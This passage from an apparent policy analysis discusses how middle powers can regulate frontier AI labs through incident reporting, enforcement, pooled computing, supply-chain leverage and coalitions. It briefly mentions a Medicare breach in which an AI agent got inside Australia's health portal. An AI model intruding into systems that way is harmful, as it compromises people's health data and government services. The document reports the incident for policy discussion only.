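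Schwab and colleagues reply that nobody could test his argument on the existing record, because earlier surveys listed laws without recording who had to do what. Their mapping suggests that middle powers have largely made the change he recommends. Most of these countries' rules concern how organisations buy and use AI, which Schwab and colleagues regard as a deliberate design rather than a failed attempt to regulate developers. They also point to a modest next step that a country could take without a treaty, attaching consequences to the findings of its own testing institute.

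Much of Leicht's argument concerns rules that would change how a lab builds its models. A duty to send a test report or an incident notice doesn't require any change to the model. He addresses disclosure briefly, and doubts that the EU's transparency rules add much to what California's SB 53 requires. That doubt is reasonable for published documents, which anyone in Canberra or Ottawa can download. But he wrote in January 2026, before the Medicare breach, and under SB 53 incident reports go to authorities in California. The law didn't require anyone to tell the Australian government that an agent had been inside its health portal.

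His prediction about enforcement is still untested, because the European Commission had not fined any lab under the AI Act by December 2026. If the first large fine leads to tariffs and the Commission backs down, he will have been right about the EU and probably about smaller powers too.

Oladimeji objects that Leicht's advice assumes a country like Canada or Britain, with working institutions and enough economic weight that the people making decisions about frontier AI consider its interests. He says Nigeria has the largest economy in Africa but almost no representation where those decisions are made. Such a country has little influence in Washington to waste, so Leicht's main concern matters less for it, but it is also less likely to be obeyed.

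### Dependence and joint action

Leicht's own plan for joint action is for middle powers to pool their money and build frontier models together. In an interview with Tom Reed recorded in June 2026, he conceded that this probably won't happen. His fallback is for each country to ask what will stay scarce if intelligence becomes abundant, and to own some of it.

Brookings has a more modest aim. It accepts that middle powers will stay dependent but wants to prevent subordination, which it defines as losing control over decisions in defence, health or industry. Europe, Japan and South Korea would share expensive work such as large training runs and testing, and each would control how it uses the results. Brookings calls regulation without independent capability "dependence management", which is a little dismissive, since it acknowledges in the same analysis that access to the European market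 has changed how large American companies behave.

The plan is also far from complete, so a government that waited for its own capability before asking the labs for test results would wait a long time. Noetra, the Japanese project that Brookings offers as a starting point, will run on about 27,500 Nvidia chips and so remain exposed to American export rules. In July 2026, the EU opened a tender for up to seven large AI computing centres, with up to €10 billion of public money. By comparison, five American companies may spend more than $700 billion this year.

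Researchers disagree about whether middle powers should use the leverage they already have. Winter-Levy thinks that a supply-chain chokepoint, a component that American labs cannot easily get elsewhere, is valuable in almost every future, and most valuable in the futures that are worst for middle powers, where progress is fast and Washington restricts the best models. Brookings would rather not treat lithography machines and memory chips as leverage, because doing so would invite the confrontation everyone wants to avoid. It expects even a friendly coalition to provoke a reaction, including licence conditions on advanced chips and pressure through security relationships.

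Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) draws on earlier cyber crises to argue that middle powers are stronger together. Chatham House's study of stalled cooperation is more pessimistic, and suggests that durable governance may come only after a crisis makes inaction more damaging than coordination. Australia's case offers some support for this, although the crisis there was small and the response was national.

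Phillips-Robins and colleagues want a coalition that includes the United States, with common standards for transparency and incident reporting among its aims. A middle power that joined would not have to choose between Washington and its own rules, if Washington agreed to share what it learned. They also describe leverage that a government can use without a coalition. Because delay is so expensive, a government that can shorten approval times for data centres has considerable freedom in what it asks for in return. Their examples are clean energy, investment in the grid and tax commitments. A government could also ask for prompt notice of incidents, and a company facing a $550 million loss for each year of delay would have little reason to refuse.
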